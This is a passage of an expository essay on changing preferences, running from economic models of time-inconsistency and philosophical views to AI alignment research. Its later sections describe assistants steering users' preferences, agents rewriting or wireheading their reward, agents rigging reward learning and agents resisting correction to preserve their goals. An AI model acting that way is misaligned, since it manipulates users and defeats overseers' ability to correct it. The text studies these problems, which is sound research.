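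If the later self goes ahead at 1/2, the earlier self's best choice is *x* = 1/2, which gives it 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If the later self drops the project there, the same choice gives −1/2. The earlier self would then do better with 0.51, which gives 0.49, and better still with 0.501, which gives 0.499. The payoff keeps rising as *x* gets closer to 1/2 but never reaches 1/2. Randomizing at the tie doesn't help, because if the later self goes ahead with probability *q*, then *x* = 1/2 gives *q* − 1/2, which is less than 1/2 unless *q* is 1.

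An obvious rule is for each self to break ties in favour of the self just before it. This rule solves the project example, but it can fail with more selves, because two earlier selves may want the same tie broken in opposite ways. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari found an example of this in 1973, in *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing*. Gul and Pesendorfer give a version with numbers, in which each of four selves counts its own consumption in full and later consumption at half:

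1. Self 1 chooses a number *g* from 0.4 to 0.8 and consumes 1 − *g*.
2. Self 2 either consumes 1 and leaves a choice to self 3, or consumes only 0.4 and locks in 1 unit each for selves 3 and 4.
3. Self 3, if it has a choice, either consumes *g* and leaves nothing, or consumes nothing and leaves 1 for self 4.

Self 3 values waiting at 0.5, so it takes *g* if *g* is above 0.5 and waits if *g* is below 0.5. Self 2 gets 1.4 from the locked option and 1.5 from consuming 1 if self 3 will wait. If self 3 will take *g* instead, consuming 1 is worth 1 + *g*/2 to self 2, which is less than 1.4 when *g* is below 0.8. So when *g* is between 0.5 and 0.8, self 2 expects self 3 to take *g* and chooses the locked option, which is what self 1 wants.

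| *g* | Self 3, if it has a choice | Self 2 | Self 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | waits | consumes 1 | 2 − *g* |
| Exactly 0.5 | waits, to suit self 2 | consumes 1 | 1.5 |
| Above 0.5 | takes *g* | locks in the later units | 2.2 − *g* |

Self 1 gets 1.69 from *g* = 0.51 and 1.699 from *g* = 0.501, but only 1.5 from *g* = 0.5, so no choice is best. If self 3 instead took *g* at the tie, self 2 would choose the locked option, and self 1 could get 1.7 by choosing 0.5.

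Changing the rule would fix this example, but Gul and Pesendorfer point out that any rule that breaks ties according to past consumption alone leads to a similar contradiction in some other decision problem. They prove that if payoffs are continuous, more consumption is always better, and successive selves disagree even over small differences, then some problem with four or more periods has no consistent plan.

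Peleg and Yaari addressed this by treating the selves as players and looking for a Nash equilibrium in which a self's act can depend on the decision problems earlier selves faced, as well as on what they consumed. Self 3 could then break the same tie differently in different problems. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this often makes behaviour and valuations discontinuous, so a tiny change in the options can produce a large change in what the person does. Economists mostly use continuous quantities so that they can apply calculus, which usually needs a continuous valuation.

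Other economists looked for conditions that guarantee a solution. In 1973, the same year as Peleg and Yaari's paper, Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues proved an existence and uniqueness theorem for consistent plans in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*. Steven Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gives sufficient conditions for the existence of a *Strotz–Pollak equilibrium*, named after Strotz and Robert Pollak, who developed the theory in 1968. This equilibrium specifies what each self would do in every situation it might face, and each act must be best for that self given what later selves would do. When a self is indifferent, the equilibrium must break the tie in a way that leaves earlier selves with a best act. In the project example, the later self goes ahead at *x* = 1/2.

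Uncertainty can also make ties harmless. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, study plans in which past decisions matter only through their effect on the current situation, such as how much wealth is left. Such plans don't always exist, but they do exist over a finite horizon if production involves even a small amount of smooth randomness. The project example shows why. Suppose the later self finds the preparation to be *x* plus an error that is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. An exact tie now has probability zero, and the chance that the later self goes ahead rises smoothly from 0 at *x* = 0.4 to 1 at *x* = 0.6. The earlier self's best choice is 0.6, which gives it a payoff of 0.4.

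Gul and Pesendorfer prefer a model in which the person can resist a later temptation. She can choose an act that isn't best by her later payoff, but she then loses some multiple of the shortfall. In the project example, suppose the multiple is 10. With *x* = 0.4, going ahead falls short of dropping the project by 0.1 on the later scale, so she loses 1. With *x* = 1/2, she loses nothing by going ahead, and this is her best choice. In this model, small changes in *x* cause only small changes in the valuation, so no tie-breaking rule is necessary. They also show that for any finite set of choices that fits the model of separate selves, some continuous preference of this kind fits equally well.

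### Choices that fit no ranking

A consistent plan may exist and still produce choices that no single ranking could explain. Take the bond again, but with only two payment dates available at a time:

- Between 4 this year and 7 next year, the owner takes the 4, because the 7 is worth 3.5 to her.
- Between 7 next year and 12 the year after, she ends up with the 7.
- Between 4 this year and 12 in two years, she waits for the 12, which is worth 6 to her.

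She chooses 4 over 7, 7 over 12, and 12 over 4. Each self has an ordinary ranking, and the cycle arises because no single self makes all three choices.

The economist Peter Hammond studied this in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). He calls choices "incoherent" if, among other things, they don't correspond to a preference relation. In his summary, in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he says that under special assumptions naive and consistent choices are coherent if and only if they coincide. He calls tastes that meet this condition "essentially consistent". The bond owner's tastes don't meet it, since with all three dates available the naive owner gets 7 and the consistent planner gets 4.

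Tastes can change without causing this trouble. Suppose a person divides 12 units of consumption over three years, her satisfaction each year is the logarithm of that year's consumption, and she again gives each later year half the weight of the current one. Her first plan is 6, 3 and 3. After a year she has 6 left and wants to split it 4 and 2. A naive person and a consistent planner both end up with 6, 4 and 2, because with logarithmic satisfaction the best share for this year doesn't depend on how later selves will divide the rest. A person with fixed weights in the ratio 3:2:1 would also choose 6, 4 and 2 and would never revise her plan.

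Pollak noticed that the two kinds of plan agree in the logarithmic case. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (2015) gives more general conditions under which they agree and an unchanging payoff function represents them. An observer who sees only how such a person spends her budget can't tell that her tastes have changed, but she herself can tell if she would have preferred to commit to 6, 3 and 3.

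### Whose payoff measures success

An equilibrium among selves predicts what a person will do but doesn't determine which outcome is best for her. The consistent planner predicts her own behaviour correctly and gets 4 from the bond, while the naive owner predicts hers wrongly and gets 7. The consistent planner does better by this year's payoff function, which values the 7 at only 3.5, but worse by the amount of money received. Precommitting to the 12 is best by both standards, but next year's self would prefer to take the 7.

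Strotz concluded from this that the usual idea of respecting a consumer's choices has no meaning here. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, so comparing their interests raises the same problems as comparing different people's. He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate and will be the next to die. His practical suggestion was to trust people's plans for dates that aren't close, such as a savings plan that starts in a couple of years. The bond's owner would satisfy this if she decided a year in advance, when all three payments are in the future and she counts each at half, and she would then choose the 12. This rule gives the self furthest from the payments an authority that the later selves could dispute.

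Gul and Pesendorfer interpret the same behaviour without a conflict between present and later selves. Suppose a consumer puts her money into an asset she can't cash early, to stop herself from spending it. On the usual reading, this benefits her present self at a later self's expense. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest instead that she has the same ranking at all times. She most prefers low spending without temptation, then giving in to temptation, and last resisting it, because resistance is so unpleasant. Locking the money away is then better for her at every date. Her choices fit both readings, so we can't tell from them whether she has one payoff function or several.

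### Three philosophical answers

Philosophers have asked the evaluative question directly. Suppose a person must decide whether to become a poet or a clerk, and that either life would change what she wants. Her scores for the two lives are:

| | Life as a poet | Life as a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Before choosing** | 8 | 4 |
| **After becoming a poet** | 2 | 9 |
| **After becoming a clerk** | 9 | 5 |

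Neither life is self-endorsing, because in each she would prefer the other. Her two selves can't settle the matter by playing a game either, because only the first self makes a choice.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) defends the view that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants or values when she acts, provided those desires aren't irrational. On this view, someone who now most wants to be a poet should become one. Parfit supports the view with an example from his own life. As a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not the desire lasted. Now that the desire has gone, it seems to give him no reason to write poems, but a theory that counts desires equally whenever they occur would still have to count it. The main objection to Parfit's view is that the present self can impose a life that every later self will hate. A person who cares nothing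 about her later wishes would have no reason to heed them unless her indifference is itself irrational. Parfit allows that it might be, but then her reasons depend partly on something other than her present desires.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses someone who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. He proposes judging each life by the preferences she would have while living it, and ignoring how she would feel about a life she never led. The poet's life then scores 2 and the clerk's scores 5, so she should become a clerk. This rule gives weight to the person who has to live with the decision, but it also favours any change that makes her easier to please. If a third life would make her narrow-minded and she would then score it 10, she should choose it, whatever she thinks of it now. The self-scoring agent has the same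 difficulty when it judges each act by the function it installs with that act.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise called the "Aggregate Utility Solution", which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as a weighted aggregation of the values of past, present and anticipated future selves. With equal weights for the self who chooses and the self who lives with the result, the poet's life scores (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and the clerk's scores (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. If the choosing self has a weight of only 1/4, the clerk's life scores higher, at 4.75 to the poet's 3.5.

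It is hard to say where the weights and the common scale come from. As with the choice between loving tea and loving coffee, the result depends on the units of each self's scores. A defender could try to match the scales using a difference in outcomes that matters equally to both selves, such as an hour of the same pain. That might fix the units, but it wouldn't set the weights. If each self sets its own weights, the choosing self can give itself all the weight, and Pettigrew's answer becomes much like Parfit's.

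### A decision process with changing rewards

The same question arises for an artificial assistant that serves a person whose preferences it can influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of a single decision-maker, the Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with one player. Their *dynamic-reward* version has five parts:

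- a set of states of the world
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" of the person, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions for the assistant
- a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action
- a reward function *R*_θ for each cognitive state θ.

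A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected sum of rewards when *R*_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the assistant can follow it without having to choose one θ over another.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores being shown them at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose that the assistant shows him the theories three times in a row, and that doing nothing throughout would score 0 by his original preferences. Three ways of adding up his rewards give very different totals:

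- If Bob's preferences at each moment score that moment, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so influencing him beats doing nothing.
- If his original preferences score every step, the total is −300.
- If his final preferences score every step, the total is +300.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the normative question remains even if the model includes Bob's preferences in the state of the world, so that one function of state and action covers everything. The modeler must still assign one number to each step. Using Bob's current score at each step is one option, but it assumes that a +100 from the later Bob can offset a −100 from the earlier one. Unlike the players in the fishing example, Bob has no agreed scale for comparing his payoffs in the two states.

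The model's structure can't determine the comparison either. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice but comes to love it, and many people would consider that influence good. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal description alone.

They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | What scores the assistant's behaviour | Main fault |
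|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's preferences at each step | rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | her preferences at the end | ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | her preferences at the start | can lock them in, or make her miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | the preferences she would have had at each step without the assistant | gives up on improving her preferences beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
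| Constrained real-time reward | her preferences at each step, with a ban on altering how they develop | may leave little to do but nothing |
| Myopic reward | her current preferences, looking one step ahead | still allows some influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | one reward function chosen as correct | someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every reachable reward function, none of which may score the policy below inaction | may permit only inaction |

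The initial-reward objective keeps the payoff function fixed, so the assistant gains nothing from changing it and has a well-defined best policy. That policy can still be bad for the person, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Their Derek wants to be a poet more than anything, but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores it at −10 per step.

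Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't remove the problem. With real-time reward, influencing Bob becomes worthwhile only at the third step, so a shorter horizon would protect him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, who can be moved from one to the other predictably and irreversibly. If the assistant can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. But a short horizon can also lead to harm, as with clickbait, which wins clicks today and erodes the user's trust later. An assistant that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not.

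Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their counterexamples cover only these eight, so they don't prove that every possible objective fails. They also leave out preferences about one's own preferences, except where a reward function happens to express them indirectly, and suggest that including these might help to capture which influence is legitimate. Bob might, for instance, have a settled wish not to be talked into things. But he could lose that wish too, and we would again have to choose between his earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic that an assistant could make acceptable trade-offs without a complete theory, as people often do when they help one another.

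### Work since 2024

Two papers from 2026 focus on how preferences develop rather than on how to satisfy them. The first, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with the systems meant to serve them. It divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. It treats the assistant's task as a control problem in which the assistant's actions steer both the world and the person's future preferences. Preferences develop well, on this account, if the process stays coherent, rests on accurate beliefs, limits manipulation, leaves the person more capable and has her endorsement on reflection. These criteria give an assistant more to aim for than her satisfaction at any one time. Someone must still choose a standard for judging how her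 preferences develop, because the criteria can conflict and her reflective endorsement may depend on which influences have already shaped her.

Tomašev and colleagues model what happens to a whole population if assistants follow their users' past values too closely. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, which it updates at a rate *r*, and pulls the user towards that estimate with strength *α*. Meanwhile the values that work best in the user's surroundings drift at a speed *v*, and the user learns from experience at a rate *w*. If random exploration is left aside and everyone's values drift together, these equations imply that users eventually trail behind the best values by a constant distance:

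lag = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*r*).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 raises it to 0.5 if the assistant updates slowly, at *r* = 0.05, but only to 0.2 if it updates at *r* = 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger *value lock-in* and favour assistants that adapt. They also describe "trust traps", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree with each other, even as both lose touch with their surroundings.

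A lag can count as harmful in the model because the model assumes that, at each moment, some set of values would serve people best in their surroundings. Bob's case has no such standard. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and that resisting a social process is sometimes a moral necessity. A person who refuses to adapt to a cruel society would have a large lag in their model, but the lag alone wouldn't show that she was wrong to refuse.

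## Agents that can rewrite or steer their own objective

An artificial agent may be able to change its future utility function, either by rewriting the function or by steering how it learns one. Suppose a program plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Because of a bug in the interface, submitting a certain command instead of a move replaces the program's utility function with one that scores every situation at 1. Everitt and colleagues use this example to study whether an agent that understood the bug would exploit it, and they prove that this depends on how the agent values the future.

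At each step in their model, the agent chooses a *world action*, such as a chess move, and the utility function it will have at the next step. It then receives a *percept*, everything it observes, including any reward. A utility function gives each history of world actions and percepts a score from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ. The functions don't score the choice of utility function itself, which avoids Cantor's contradiction.

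The agent can install any utility function on its menu at any step. Real systems have less freedom, but a proof that such an agent would leave its goals alone also covers agents with fewer options. By choosing its utility function, the agent can also control its later behaviour, because any policy is optimal under a function that gives 1 when the latest action follows the policy and 0 when it doesn't.

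Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A chess program that improves with practice can follow a single policy throughout, because a policy may respond to a longer history with a better move.

### Three ways to value the future

To compare plans, an agent needs a utility function to score each future step and a prediction of how it will act at that step. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

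- A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the function it installs at that step, and expects its current policy to choose all its actions.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every future step by the function it has now. It also expects its current policy to choose all its actions, as if a new utility function wouldn't change its behaviour.
- A *realistic* agent scores every future step by the function it has now, but expects each action to come from whatever policy its changes have produced by then.

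Write *h*₁ for the history up to the end of step 1, *h*₂ for the history up to the end of step 2, and so on. At step 1 the agent has the function *u*₁ and chooses *u*₂. A hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of

*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

and the other two maximize the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

For example, suppose the chess program's original function gives 0.6 for each step in which it plays properly and 0 for each step in which it idles, and γ is 0.5. If every situation scored 1, the program would have no reason to play, so assume it would idle. It is about to make a proper move, and can either keep its original function or permanently replace it with one that always gives 1.

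| | Keeps its function | Installs the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | 1.2 | 2 |
| **Ignorant** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Realistic** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Playing properly forever is worth 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + … = 1.2. The hedonistic agent values the change at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The ignorant agent scores the future by its old function and wrongly expects to go on playing, so it values both options equally. The realistic agent foresees that it will get 0.6 for this move and nothing afterwards.

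### What each agent does with the power to change

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each kind of agent, and the one for hedonistic agents has the shortest proof. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A policy that installs the constant function 1 at every step achieves this maximum, so it is optimal.

This holds whatever world actions the policy includes, so the chess program may play, idle or resign. The same kind of tie left the agent in the A/B example free to do careful or careless work. Better foresight doesn't change this, because the theorem still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its later policies. The agent can know that it will stop playing chess, but the function it uses to score that future doesn't penalize stopping.

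Everitt and colleagues worry most that a hedonistic agent could come to care only about its own survival, so that it can keep enjoying its scores. They note that it might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and leave open what determines which happens.

If two policies choose the same world actions but install different functions at one step, and neither responds to past installations, an ignorant agent predicts the same actions and percepts from both. It scores both by its current function, so it values them equally. The agent may therefore keep its function or replace it with a disastrous one, depending only on how it breaks ties.

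The theorem for realistic agents starts from an agent whose first policy is optimal by its original function, *u*₁. It concludes that every policy the agent later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by *u*₁:

1. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a new policy that would act worse by *u*₁ than the original policy after some possible percept.
2. The agent could take the same world action now and keep the original policy for the next step.
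3. Keeping the original policy is at least as good by *u*₁ after every percept, and strictly better after the one in step 1. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so keeping the original policy has a strictly higher expected value.
4. The agent was choosing optimally by *u*₁, so it would not adopt the worse policy. Any policy it does adopt must choose optimally too, and the same argument then applies to the next change.

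A realistic agent may still modify itself, for instance by adopting a different function that leads to the same moves. Even the constant function would be harmless to the chess program if the program happened to break every tie in favor of proper play. The theorem also doesn't cover situations the agent will never reach, where a new policy could act badly without affecting what happens.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well as measured by *u*₁, since it maximizes expected *u*₁. The theorem also shows that the agent's later policies stay consistent with *u*₁ without a penalty for self-modification or a rule against it.

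### Why optimal policies exist

An optimal policy exists for all three kinds of agent, which suggests that an agent with power over its own utility function can have an equilibrium. One optimal policy for the hedonistic agent is to always install the constant function.

Everitt and colleagues show that the realistic agent can do as well as possible without ever changing its function. Whatever functions an agent installs, it takes some world action after each series of percepts, and an ordinary policy that takes the same world actions without self-modification has the same value. A best ordinary policy exists because there are finitely many world actions and percepts and discounting limits how much distant steps can matter, and no self-modifying policy does better. The same argument covers the ignorant agent, whose current function scores only world actions and percepts.

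The hedonistic result is less secure, because it requires the constant function to be one of the available options. If the available scores came ever closer to 1 without reaching it, the chess program would have no optimal policy, just as the self-scoring agent had no best option.

### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent never modifies itself if it chooses its action and next policy together, values both by its present utility function, and keeps its current policy whenever doing so ties for best. Hibbard justifies the tie-breaking rule on the grounds that modification takes effort, which an agent has no reason to spend if nothing improves.

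His proof is by contradiction. If the agent changed its policy, the new policy would have to do strictly better after some observation. But the current policy already selects the best available option after every observation, so no other policy can do better.

Hibbard compares his result with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function. The program makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function.

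Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result depends on a tie-breaking rule under which an indifferent agent doesn't modify itself. Under that rule, an ignorant agent would never modify itself either, because it is always indifferent. Hibbard therefore shows that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, while their own theorem shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless. They consider the second result more relevant to safety, since a designer wants to know that things can't go wrong.

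Hibbard also assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Without this assumption, the result can fail. For example, the bond owner who wants to wait for the 12 but expects to take the 7 would rewrite next year's weights if she could, because this would increase her payoff under her present payoff function.

### What a realistic agent still gets wrong

A realistic agent protects the utility function it starts with, including any mistakes in it, so it has a reason to resist if its designers later try to correct them. Researchers call the willingness to accept such corrections *corrigibility*. A realistic agent may also stop itself from exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

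The theorem also does not prevent the agent from tampering with its inputs. The chess program's original function scores the reward the program receives, so a realistic version would leave the function alone but might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues call this *wireheading* and treat it separately because it changes the evidence the function scores rather than the function itself.

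Letting an agent learn its function as it goes can avoid fixing a mistaken one at the start. But if learning means replacing *u*₁ with new functions, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

### Learning a reward function while maximizing it

A designer could instead build the learning into what the agent maximizes. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. A *learning process* is a rule that takes the complete history *h* of actions and observations and gives a probability to each possible reward function. The agent maximizes the expected value of

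the sum over all reward functions *R* of P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*).

This sum is itself a fixed function of the history, so the agent has an optimal policy. The danger is that the agent's actions affect the probabilities P(*R* | *h*) as well as the rewards *R*(*h*), so it may do well by learning a function that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that restrict this:

- A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
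- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about the environment. Otherwise it is *influenceable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because gathering evidence can't change the conclusion an agent should expect on average. But an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

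### A child who asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who must decide between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. The learning process is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

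| The child's beliefs | Expected reward from asking mother | Expected reward from asking father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker and father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and either parent will reveal it.

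With four equally likely pairs of answers, the child can't expect to push the result towards banking, but no prior fact settles the right career. In one of the four worlds, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of the banker function, so if a prior fact settled the career, that function would have to be right in every world where she says banker, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, the doctor function would have to be right in this world too. Both can't be right, so the career depends on which parent the child asks.

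When the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child chooses a reward function by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing from the answer. The child asks the mother because the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1. This comparison again depends on units, since the child would ask the father if the doctor function gave 20.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 under the banker function, while asking the father would earn 1 under the doctor function. But asking the father would have scored higher under either function, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor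 function.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also prove that for every riggable process, one can replace the original reward functions with others, while preserving averages, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward in this way.

### Reversing a reward without rigging it

An agent can manipulate an unriggable process in other ways. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 if white wins, and if it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing the sides.

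The agent has an even chance of each reward function with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when its own side loses. Losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one. For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, the matching process uses these reward functions:

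- If both parents would say banker, the right function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function.
- If both would say doctor, the two functions change places.
- If they would disagree, it is half of each.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father would agree. The two possibilities average to the banker function, so the child behaves as before.

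This equivalence is less reassuring than it may seem, because two processes with the same average results also have the same optimal behaviour. The chess player's uninfluenceable counterpart would therefore swap its reward too. An uninfluenceable process protects the reward function from the agent, but the agent will behave well only if the environment determines a sensible function.

### The counterfactual remedy

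Armstrong and colleagues give a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with three instructions that someone might give to a new agent:

- "Maximize the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago." The agent can't influence this reward function.
- "Maximize the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour." The agent can write its own.
- "Maximize the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we hadn't turned you on." The agent can still write a message and put it in the envelope, but the message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

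The last instruction uses a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. To apply the method generally, the designer picks a default policy. In each environment, the right reward function is whatever the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. The agent can follow a different policy, but doing so can't change that reward function.

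They tested this in a simulated grid with four columns and three rows. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money on the square to its north and a stethoscope on the square to its south. Collecting the money scores 10 under the banker function, collecting the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the score. Before asking either parent, an agent gives each function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career.

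| Beliefs about the parents | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the correct function | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | asks father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
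| They agree, either career equally likely | asks father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it still walks over to ask her because only her actual answer makes the banker function certain. The detour reduces the reward by 0.4 under either function. In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids asking. Taking the money is then worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move.

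The counterfactual agent does better partly because of how Armstrong and colleagues define success. If the default policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct. The designer's choice of default therefore serves as an external standard, and it may be wrong.

The method also makes the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, the designer must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

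### Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal

Some writers, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argue that almost any intelligent agent would protect its present goal, whatever the goal is. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also pursue it, so it will tend to preserve that goal. *Instrumental succession* explains that a "drive" here means a tendency, not a conscious urge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the drives as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals.

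*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the argument that an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function won't take an action it predicts would change that function, because it would then stop maximizing the original one. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues show that for this to hold, the agent must also judge the future by its current function. A hedonistic agent doesn't, so it can predict the change perfectly and still welcome it.

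Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis is about agents with any final goal, so its defenders appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating this:

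1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Before an agent abandons a goal, it can take all the means that the goal then requires.
3. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it doesn't need to take any means to it.
4. There is therefore no time at which the agent fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

One critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts an example from the paper in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping the goal is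 a necessary means to getting it painted.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive its future self of the means to its goal, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian abandons her goal of finishing the wall, she no longer has that goal when she fails to finish it, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic replies that Marian is irrational because she neglects an obvious necessary step while she still has the goal. On this view, failure isn't what makes someone irrational, since a person can do everything right and still fail through bad luck.

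Their disagreement depends on whether Marian's desire is conditional on her continuing to have it. If she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she cares about it tomorrow, leaving the button alone defeats what she wants. If she wants to paint it only for as long as she has the desire, she loses nothing when the desire goes. Many ordinary desires are conditional in this way. A person who wants pizza tonight usually doesn't want to eat it if she loses her appetite. The young Parfit's desire to be a poet was unconditional, because he wanted to be one whether or not the desire lasted.

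A realistic agent's goal is unconditional by definition, because the agent scores the whole future with its current function. The theorem about realistic agents describes what follows from having such a goal. Southan and colleagues deny that means-rationality alone requires an agent to treat its goals as unconditional, so the theorem doesn't refute them.

Other critics think the argument covers only very short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips now, and one of them also replaces the agent's goal of making paperclips with the goal of making cakes. An agent that counts only the next step's paperclips is indifferent between the two actions, but one that counts all its future paperclips rejects the change because it would stop making them. One commenter adds that planning two steps ahead is enough to make an agent keep its goal, unless the new goal would lead to an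 equally good second step.

Southan answers that the paper isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't predict that agents will change their goals. When a commenter suggests that the argument repeats the theorem on hedonistic agents, he replies that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, though it need not satisfy anything either.

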